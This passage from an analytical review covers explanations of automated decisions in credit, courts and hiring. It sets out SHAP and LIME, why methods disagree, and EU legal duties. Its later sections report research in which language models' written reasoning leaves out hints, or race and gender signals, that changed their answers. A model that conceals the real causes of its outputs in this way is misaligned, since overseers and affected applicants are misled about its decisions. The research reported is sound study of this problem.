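Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations on 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no explanation, one received scores for the importance of each input, one received point counterfactuals, and one received interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives a single value that would have changed the outcome, for example that an income of €32,000 would have been enough for a loan. An interval counterfactual gives a range of such values, for example €32,000 to €40,000.

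When participants saw the AI's prediction along with any explanation they were given, those who had intervals estimated the real price significantly better than those who had no explanation, but the other two explanation groups did not. When participants saw only the facts about a house and had to guess what the AI would predict, none of the explanations made a significant difference. This is almost the reverse of the apartment-price results, in which the simple visible formula improved people's predictions of the model but not their estimates of the price.

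In the last part, participants chose between relying on the AI and on themselves. People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, except when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Relying on the AI was mostly wise, since it generally made smaller errors than people. The experiment did not test whether the same people would have recognised a serious mistake by the AI. Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, because the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant.

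Intervals might still address one of lawyers' complaints about single counterfactuals. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts assessed explanations of a credit decision against the GDPR. One method suggested a change that would have altered the result. Some experts found its explanations fairly intelligible and others "hardly helpful", but they agreed that it was unclear what any other change in the person's circumstances would do. A range shows the effect of some other changes. Not knowing these effects can hurt an applicant with several problems. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that people who learn only one of three reasons for a refused benefit may fix it, apply again and be refused again. That study used language models to simulate the readers, so it does not show how often people would make this mistake.

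Some of the better results come from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones than clinicians who did not. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to produce this result. But the review also lists this study among three that reported excessive reliance or a related bias, which was most likely when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, the factors with the most consistent effects were whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI, while explainability had less consistent effects.

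Professional knowledge gives people something to compare an explanation with, but it does not always stop them from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged tutoring tasks, sometimes with wrong suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave only a label, tutors missed 66 percent of the questions it got wrong, and lay people missed 75.5 percent. The tutors' advantage was no longer significant when the AI gave only written reasoning. Well-phrased reasons may have made the tutors more willing to set aside what they knew. *A Comprehensive Perspective* describes an earlier experiment with over 1,500 people, which also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even incorrect ones.

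Explanations mostly helped when people could compare them with something they already knew. The FCA's participants could check the wrong entry against a profile they knew to be correct, and clinicians could compare a recommendation with their own medical judgement. Explanations did the most harm when they gave a rule and people had no independent view of what the rule should be. This pattern fits most of the results, but the tasks varied so much that it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it in a single experiment.

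### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also affect whether people want to contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The results appeared on 10 November 2026 in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, which does not identify a published paper.

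| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The explanations worked largely by making people feel that the process was fair. The most important part of this was feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand decisions affecting them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, had earlier reported similar findings from two experiments. People considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but making the AI's decisions more interpretable and giving litigants a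 hearing reduced the difference.

The effect on appeals is large, but people who were given an explanation still leaned towards appealing, with an average above the middle of the scale. The case was also imaginary, and someone who has really lost a home or custody of a child might care less about a courteous explanation.

The value of the higher trust depends on whether the rulings were right, although the press release presents it as good news for courts. Explanations could save litigants money and courts time by persuading people to drop hopeless appeals, but they could also leave errors uncorrected by persuading people to accept wrong rulings. The reported results do not distinguish between these effects. The researchers could test for them by giving some participants a ruling with a mistake that the explanation reveals, as Belton and colleagues did with loans, and comparing how often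 people appeal against sound and unsound rulings.

### Do explanations mostly serve the decision-maker?

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that explanations of AI decisions are good at getting people to accept the decisions but poor at almost everything else they are legally meant to do. It identifies four purposes for which the law requires decision-makers to give reasons: to improve the decision, to enable people to challenge it, to respect the autonomy of those involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

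In their view, explanations to affected people largely fail at the first three. Having to write down reasons makes a judge think more slowly and worry about how colleagues and higher courts will react, but it has no such effect on an algorithm. Explanation methods give specialists a clue to investigate but don't give lay people something they can use to fight a decision, and a lender has little incentive to supply an applicant with good arguments. They also doubted that a machine could acknowledge anyone's autonomy. They made an exception for authority, citing research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They concluded that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

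The experiments support the claim about authority. In the Dublin experiment, explanations raised trust and made people less likely to say they would appeal, without any evidence that the ruling was sound. In the FCA's experiment, people became more confident but worse at judging faulty logic. Neither study gave people empty or misleading explanations, so the effect does not depend on bad faith.

The evidence on challenging decisions is mixed. Participants who saw the algorithm's logic accepted more faulty refusals, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues would expect. But nearly all of them noticed the incorrect entry, and applicants can probably prove a mistaken record more easily than any other ground for a challenge. Some complaints about SCHUFA's new score also depended on people knowing its rules.

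User experiments cannot test whether disclosure serves the first purpose, because they leave out the people who build and choose the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say a duty to explain might influence designers, but they think the effect is probably small. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular suggests it could be larger, because a rule against models that prevent lenders from giving accurate reasons takes effect before any applicant reads a letter. The feeling of respect in the Dublin results is only weak evidence about the third purpose, since people can feel respected by a process that does not treat them well.

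Some who share the worry about authority still want to keep the right. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case lets companies select explanations that calm people down without helping them contest anything, and that overworked authorities will probably take a long time to settle trade secret disputes. The ruling does require an accurate explanation, so Metikoš goes too far in writing that the GDPR provides no right to one, but the complaint that people cannot check it is sound. Metikoš would strengthen the right, and hopes that courts will read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring interpretable models and access for critical outsiders.

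A defender of explanation rights can also reply that applicants can take an explanation to a lawyer, a consumer organisation or an expert, who is better placed to question a rule. All the experiments here tested people working alone. Philosophers add a reason for giving explanations that does not depend on error rates. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to value contesting a decision: it can correct mistakes, and it respects litigants' dignity. On the second view, people are owed reasons even if they make poor use of them. That view justifies giving an explanation, but not one that makes people less likely to notice that a court or lender has wronged them.

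The most practical answer is to make companies test their explanations. The FCA's Consumer Duty, a set of rules for British financial firms, already requires them to test, where appropriate, whether their communications support good outcomes for customers. A lender could send test readers a mix of correct and faulty refusals and count how many of each they challenge. A good explanation would reduce challenges only to the correct refusals. If it also reduced challenges to the faulty ones, it would be leading readers to defer to the lender even when the lender was wrong.

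## Explanation methods that disagree about the same decision

Before a lender can test its refusal letters on readers, it has to decide which reasons to give. If its model is too complex to follow, the reasons usually come from a post-hoc method, and the lender has many to choose from. Two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal even if neither contains a mistake.

### How SHAP and LIME work

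SHAP, which scored highest in Sovrano and colleagues' ranking for the AI Act, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. SHAP applies it to a model's inputs. It divides among them the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a comparison person, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the comparison person's data.
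2. Replace the entries one by one with the applicant's, and note how much each replacement changes the output.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement.
4. Average the changes for each input.

The order matters because the effect of one entry can depend on which others have already changed. As a formula, the Shapley value of input i is:

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

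Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the comparison person's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley values for all inputs add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the comparison person. Users of SHAP usually compare the applicant with the average over a dataset instead. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so the software often estimates the Shapley values from a sample of those sets.

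LIME builds a surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the complex model only for people similar to the applicant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, describes the procedure:

1. Create many altered copies of the applicant's data that stay close to the original.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a linear formula, with one weight for each input, to the model's results.
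4. Report the weights as the influence of each input.

The average squared difference between the surrogate formula's results and the model's results measures how well the formula imitates the model. The user decides how much the copies may differ from the original.

### One refusal, several correct answers

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and no missed payments. It outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. One applicant has a low income and a missed payment, and the person used for comparison meets both conditions.

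The Shapley calculation starts from the comparison person's output of 1. If income changes first, the output falls to 0, and the missed payment then makes no further difference. If the missed payment comes first, it accounts for the whole fall and income for none of it. The averages are:

income: (−1 + 0) ÷ 2 = −½

missed payment: (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −½

Another method starts with the applicant's actual data and changes one factor at a time. Raising the income or removing the missed payment does not change the decision, because the model still rejects the applicant for the other factor. The method therefore gives each factor a score of zero. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved the loan if both the income and the payment record had been different.

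LIME's weights depend on the copies it uses. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of a high income and, independently, a 50 percent chance of a clean record, the best linear formula gives both factors a weight of 0.5. If both chances are 10 percent, both weights fall to 0.1, because a high income helps a copy only if its record is also clean, and few of these copies have a clean record.

| Method | Income | Missed payment | Question it answers |
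|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −½ | −½ | How much of the gap between the applicant and the approved person belongs to each factor? |
| One change at a time | 0 | 0 | Would changing this factor alone have led to approval? |
| Counterfactual | Must change | Must change | What is the smallest change that leads to approval? |
| LIME, varied copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does a better value help, on average, among these copies? |
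| LIME, closer copies | 0.1 | 0.1 | The same, among copies more like the applicant |

All of these answers are correct, but an applicant who receives only one could easily misread it. If the lender writes that the missed payment accounted for half of the result, the applicant might clear up the payment record and expect to be halfway to a loan, but the lender would refuse them again. If the lender writes instead that removing the missed payment would not have changed the decision, the applicant might not check whether it was really theirs.

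### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of this problem. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

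The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four methods that measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its inputs. One of their six measures was feature agreement:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both methods' top lists ÷ length of each list

If two top-five lists share three inputs, the agreement is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Other measures count a shared input only if it has the same rank in both lists or pushes the result in the same direction.

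One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 American defendants, along with a risk score for reoffending from a system called COMPAS. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings of the facts that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset with 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants. It was stronger still for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about images when both divided them into the same regions.

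In the last part of the study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and chose which to rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The group was small and about half were academics, so the figure is a rough guide to industry practice. But the participants knew the methods, and a loan applicant would have even less basis for choosing.

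Later research has explained much of the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many comparisons are between methods that calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and measure against the same baseline. A conflict that remains after these checks is better evidence that a method is unreliable. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every property people would reasonably want, so a better method will not end the disagreement.

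*GRANITE* (2026) identifies two sources of disagreement. Methods differ in how they divide an effect that two inputs have only in combination, as in the invented model above. They also differ in how they treat inputs that tend to go together, such as income and savings. One method may combine a low income with large savings, while another uses only realistic combinations. The paper proposes a way to find groups of cases for which the methods agree.

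The explanation also depends on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied SHAP to different models that made identical predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the SHAP rankings differed substantially in 35.4 percent of cases. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the large differences were between types, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees. Each ranking can be faithful to its own model, so these differences are not errors. But an applicant whom both models would refuse gets a reason that depends on which model the lender uses.

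Researchers have also proposed many metrics for judging which explanation is most faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that, with so many metrics, users are still unsure how to proceed.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

A developer looking for faults in a model can run several explanation methods and learn from each. A lender explaining a refusal has less reason to be thorough, because the applicant may use the explanation against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that a company in an adversarial situation can, without falsifying anything, pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to challenge.

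Their experiments tested how much room each choice gives the company.

| What the company chooses | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Four methods, for one person's predicted income | SHAP gave a large share to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains |
| The counterfactual | Possible counterfactuals for people in the German loan data | More than 100 for each person |
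| The model | Two models of the loan data with similar accuracy | Fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical person also worked for the other |
| The comparison group | SHAP values for one person in artificial data, measured against their own group or against everyone | Almost the whole attribution moved from one input to the other |

The last result is a more extreme version of the choice American lenders have when they pick an average for their credit notices. A method's settings, such as how widely LIME spreads its copies, allow further choice.

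In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on diagnoses they had assigned at random. The first was right 96 percent of the time and the second 36 percent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. SHAP may still have worked correctly, because it shows what a model does and not how accurate it is. A plausible attribution is therefore not evidence that the model works.

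These experiments show that a company could steer its explanations, but not that any company has done so, and none of them involved a real lender. The law has also changed since 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The Court of Justice now requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". This rules out invented reasons, but a company could still choose a true reason that suits it.

A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the comparison group, or by making companies register their choices before they decide any cases. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers can recommend good values for some settings and rule out unreasonable methods, but they see no objective way to choose among the rest. The regulator would not need one, because even an arbitrary rule would stop a company from changing methods after seeing who complains.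 But the company would still choose the model and its training data, which both affect the explanation.

An outside examiner with permission to run the model on test cases could limit the freedom further by checking whether the company's explanations match the model's decisions. Bordt and colleagues think the explanations would then be useless, because the examiner could test directly for problems such as discrimination, using data the company had not selected. Access to the code and training data would also reveal whether the company had tampered with the explanation method, but few authorities have the staff to use such access fully.

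Their argument is convincing when applied to regulators, but less so when applied to an individual applicant, who cannot query the model and may have only the letter. A prescribed explanation method would help that applicant more than an examiner who never looks at their case.

### Can an explanation prove that a decision was wrong?

Even an honestly chosen explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König examined LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, which produces short if-then rules. They proved that these methods can at most reveal that there is an error somewhere among similar cases, and the error may not be in the disputed one.

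Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €30,000, and the counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved her if she earned €30,100. The applicant may reasonably object that two people with such similar incomes deserve the same decision. If she is right, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at €30,100.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. It might give a positive weight to the size of the loan, which would mean that asking for more money improves the applicant's chances. Most people would find this absurd, but it proves only that the model's estimate of someone's chance of repaying is wrong, perhaps by too little to change any decision. The applicant's intuition is correct in both examples, but it will often be wrong. For example, a lender may have good legal reasons to treat people aged 17 and 18 differently.

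The three researchers recommend other kinds of evidence. A loan applicant can prove that an entry is wrong and, if the lender lets people run the model on corrected data, that correcting it changes the result. A person can also present facts that the model didn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts of an essay.

Finally, they suggest disclosing how much equally good models disagree, calculated in the same way as Frohnapfel and colleagues' conflict ratio. If 200 models split 120 to 80 on whether to approve an applicant, at least 80 of them are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong. The lender can rebut this only by giving a good reason to prefer its own model.

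The result concerns only decisions judged by the lender's own aims, such as lending to people who will repay. It doesn't cover challenges to those aims or to the law's limits on them. A counterfactual that reveals a penalty for age could support a discrimination claim, even if it doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

The other limit is the standard of proof. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* requires only evidence of a "serious possibility of error" to trigger a review, and the €30,100 counterfactual might meet that standard. This standard is also closer to the GDPR, since Article 22 lets people obtain human intervention without first proving a mistake. Applicants would still need better evidence to win the review.

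### Explanation Cards

Four of the researchers behind these criticisms have since helped propose a remedy. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that every explanation should come with a plain-language statement of what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. The provider would have to work out and write this statement.

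One of their examples is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have secured a loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older will not matter. Either assumption may be false if the model is complex.

The researchers made a sample card for a similar case, using German credit data. Its advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference to the advice, but a new job or another dependant might change it. The card also describes which other applicants would receive the same advice.

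Their other card is for a doctor using SHAP to examine a prediction of heart disease. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about zero for patients of 53. The doctor cannot infer from this that the predicted risk would rise if the 43-year-old were older, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs. In one of the researchers' examples, the SHAP values rose with age while the patient's predicted risk fell. The software therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age in the model, and plots the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk. If the two are far apart, the card displays a warning not to read the SHAP values as the effect of age.

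A card would correct the misreading in the two-factor loan example. It could state that each factor has a value of minus one half but that improving only one would not change the decision. It would also show when an explanation supports no useful conclusion, something lenders have little reason to admit voluntarily.

Günther and colleagues have not tested the proposal and leave user studies to future work. Testing matters because the FCA's experiment suggests that people can feel better informed while judging decisions worse. The loan card also explains a decision tree, which a lender could often show to the applicant directly. Cards don't stop a company from choosing a convenient method or counterfactual, so they would work best alongside a rule that fixes those choices.

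The researchers suggest that cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act and give deployers material for explanations under Article 86. Disclosing on a card that an explanation is unreliable would be honest, but it would not by itself give an affected person the "clear and meaningful" explanation that Article 86 requires.

### Justification in place of explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Łukasz Górski (2026) thinks better instructions for technical explanations wouldn't solve the underlying problem. He calls purely technical explanations of credit scores a "regulatory fiction", meaning that lenders comply on paper while consumers learn nothing they can use. Developers created these explanation methods for their own purposes, and in earlier studies lawyers found the results alien to the facts and arguments they normally work with.

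Górski compares a lender to a judge. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the result, not a report of which neurons fired in the judge's brain. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

The bank might justify the two-factor refusal by saying that it lends only to people whose income covers the repayments and who have paid reliably, and then citing the applicant's payslip and missed payment. This justification is more useful than two values of minus one half because the applicant could dispute either fact or argue that the policy is unreasonable.

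The justification may be unrelated to the decision. If the model refused the applicant because of their postcode, the same letter would be just as persuasive and would hide the problem. The Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case does not allow such a justification, and the Consumer Credit Directive, on which Górski mainly relies, also requires an account of the automated processing itself.

Górski is not entirely consistent about this. The paper's summary calls for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation, but its main argument would leave the model's exact workings undisclosed. The summary's position is easier to defend. Under it, a lender would first establish what produced the refusal and then justify refusing someone on that ground. Górski also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, but acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts. Even a fluent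 letter would therefore need to be checked against what actually produced the decision.

Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed research meant to connect law with explanation methods and found that most of it fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues had already observed that the debate concentrated on the AI Act and neglected other areas of law.

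Some technical papers from 2026 rely on outdated accounts of the law. Thackshanaramana places the GDPR's right to an explanation in Article 22, although the Court of Justice found it in Article 15. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites a 2017 article to support its claim that data protection law does not require faithful explanations, but the Court's 2025 judgment contradicts that claim. Engineers who rely on such accounts may build tools for a duty that no longer exists in that form.

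### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, which would avoid the problem of conflicting explanations. A post-hoc explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it in some cases. If it never did, the lender could make decisions with the explanation and discard the model.

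If the lender publishes the two-factor loan rule, for example, the applicant can see that the decision changes only if both factors do, and can also calculate the Shapley values. The lender's choice of summary no longer matters, because the applicant can derive any summary from the rule.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* adds that people who challenge a LIME or SHAP explanation are challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. This describes LIME fairly, since LIME fits a separate formula. It describes SHAP less well, because SHAP values come from the model's own outputs and add up exactly when the software calculates them in full. SHAP's weakness is that very different models can produce the same values.

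Interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than complex ones in the datasets that Bordt and colleagues used, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. On the German loan data, a complex model was right 76 percent of the time and logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, 74 percent. On data about diabetes patients, a complex model was right 74 percent of the time and a linear one 71 percent. With only 1,000 people in the loan data, the two-point gap could be chance. But if the gap is real, a bank with a million applicants would make 20,000 more mistakes with the simpler model, including refusing some creditworthy applicants. Whether those extra mistakes are acceptable depends partly on how many mistakes applicants could find and correct by reading the rule.

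Górski objects that even simple models take some skill to follow, and that banks that use them do so mainly to help their own developers. The experiments on apartment prices and loan refusals also found that people who can see a rule may overlook its faults. These are good reasons not to rely on applicants alone. But consumer organisations, journalists and courts can also read a published rule, without asking the lender to run anything for them.

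Lenders can also choose among interpretable models, because many simple rules may fit the same records about equally well. A lender could pick the rule that looks most innocent, such as one that uses the length of a person's credit history and avoids mentioning age. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. SCHUFA's points table provides some evidence from practice, since the company still chose the criteria but consumers could see which ones worked against them.

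## Language models that assess job applicants: stated reasons and internal analysis

A lender can replace a complex credit model with a points table because its records consist of amounts, dates and counts, whereas an employer starts with CVs and cover letters written in applicants' own words. Some recruitment software now passes these documents to a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text that writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. The EU AI Act classes this use as high-risk, as it does credit scoring.

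Suppose a company has such a model score applicants for a payroll job from 0 to 100 and interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. One applicant gets 61, with a note that she lacks experience with large payroll systems. A method such as SHAP could divide the invented loan score among its three inputs, but a CV has no fixed list of inputs. The model may have responded to a job title, a school, a gap between jobs or a spelling mistake, and someone has to decide what counts as a factor before any method can measure its effect.

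The model can also write a fluent reason for whatever score it gives. If the applicant had scored 85, it could just as easily have praised the versatility she gained in a small firm. A credit model that outputs only a number doesn't create this problem, because nobody mistakes the number for an explanation.

### Who holds the evidence

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines what the AI Act requires of a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The research team worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then makes the decision. If the extraction step misses a job on the second page of a CV, the model's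 statement that the applicant lacks experience may accurately reflect the incomplete data it received.

Three organisations usually hold parts of the evidence about a ranking.

| Organisation | Role under the AI Act | What it can see | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer | Applications, scores and final decisions | The instructions given to the model, and its version |
| Software vendor | Provider of the recruitment system | Those instructions, the ranking software and its own test results | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and details of that training |
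| Model developer | Provider of the general-purpose model | The weights, the training methods and every update | The employer's reasons for its final decisions |

The vendor must show that the whole system complies, including the part it didn't build. Under the Act, the developer has to give vendors only general information about the model and its training, while the authorities can obtain a more detailed file. Punzi and colleagues think a voluntary EU code of practice for developers leaves most of this gap. The vendor and developer are also supposed to agree in writing, under the Act, on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The EU's AI Office has not yet published the template contract terms that could help, and a small vendor has little power to negotiate its own terms with a large developer.

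The employer owes the applicant an explanation under Article 86, though it can see little of how the system works. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a ranking tool without a vendor also takes on the provider's duties, because under Article 25 whoever puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use counts as its provider.

Records often lack the information needed to explain a decision. Piernot and Ana Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt or the thresholds. If the developer has updated the model since the payroll applicant's rejection, it may be impossible to reproduce her score of 61.

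Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions. One question is whether the information given to recruiters "accurately reflect[s] the algorithmic process that generated the output", and how the provider verified this. Another is whether the provider can see the whole computation, including the parts that other companies' components perform. Providers must also describe tests showing that recruiters can detect anomalies, and explain how they tell recruiters that two candidates' scores are too close to separate.

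This reading of the Act is much more demanding than the check by Buscemi and colleagues, which a provider could pass by explaining technical terms in plain language. But it is the researchers' own interpretation, and they have not yet tested it with users. A vendor that relies on a closed model would struggle to answer the question about accuracy. It could offer the model's own reasoning, an analysis of the model's internal computation, or tests of how changing the application affects the ranking.

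### The model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation. Recruiters can read it without technical training, and producing it costs the vendor very little.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether such reasoning mentions something that changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their experiment and repeats it with other models. It has four steps:

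1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's formatting.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Further training that rewarded the models for their answers raised these figures only modestly. When such training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

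*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites these results to argue that stated reasoning is not enough to make a model interpretable. By the paper's definition, stated reasoning is faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. A model that leaves out a decisive hint fails the last condition. In another of the paper's examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change, so its correct final answer cannot have come from the steps it wrote down.

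*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models assessing job applicants can leave an influence on their decisions out of their stated reasoning, as models did with planted hints in exam questions. Karvonen and Marks gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percent higher for Black and female candidates. The signal reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

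Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. An explanation in words always leaves something out because it compresses a vast computation. Zaman and Srivastava had models answer the same hinted questions many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 attempts was almost 90 percent for one model and below 50 percent for two others.

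This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only 10 percent of attempts has about an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. An employer sends an applicant one explanation and cannot tell which of 16 versions is the complete one.

Their other main experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention it, and gave it to the model with the original question, without the hint. They then measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

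indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the original reasoning)

With the professor's hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. Most of the models were small, and the automated judge made many mistakes in deciding whether a text mentioned the hint, although the researchers checked some of their results with a stricter method.

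The reply gives researchers a good reason to keep studying stated reasoning, but it does little to help a rejected applicant. If she was rejected because of her school and the stated reasoning doesn't mention it, she lacks the fact she needs, whether the reasoning is considered incomplete or unfaithful.

Young tested twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Several came out in late 2025 or early 2026. Depending on the model, the twelve mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the cases in which it had changed their answer. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The overall rate was 69.7 percent under one method of judging and 82.6 percent under another. None of the twelve is among the strongest models an employer could use at the end of 2026.

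Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, using a rough keyword count. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. One of OpenAI's open models mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. If recruitment software displays only the final answer, the recruiter doesn't see the reasoning, which is more informative.

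A recruiter can still treat stated reasons as claims to check. If the payroll applicant's CV shows that she has used large payroll systems, the note is wrong and she can contest it with a reference from her old employer. If she has not used them, the note is true but may have had no effect on her score. Where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, the employer must explain the procedure "actually applied", which the note alone does not establish. For a regulator, reasoning that counts an applicant's ethnicity against them is evidence of a problem, but reasoning that never mentions ethnicity is not evidence that the model ignored it.

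### Analysis of the model's internal computation

Researchers who study what happens inside neural networks call their field "interpretability". The AI Act's text does not mention this sense of the word, and Article 13 refers only to interpreting a system's output. One of the field's methods is to trace a circuit, the set of internal parts that together produced a particular output. In outline, researchers:

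1. run the model on one text and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers;
2. break these down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as numbers close to 36;
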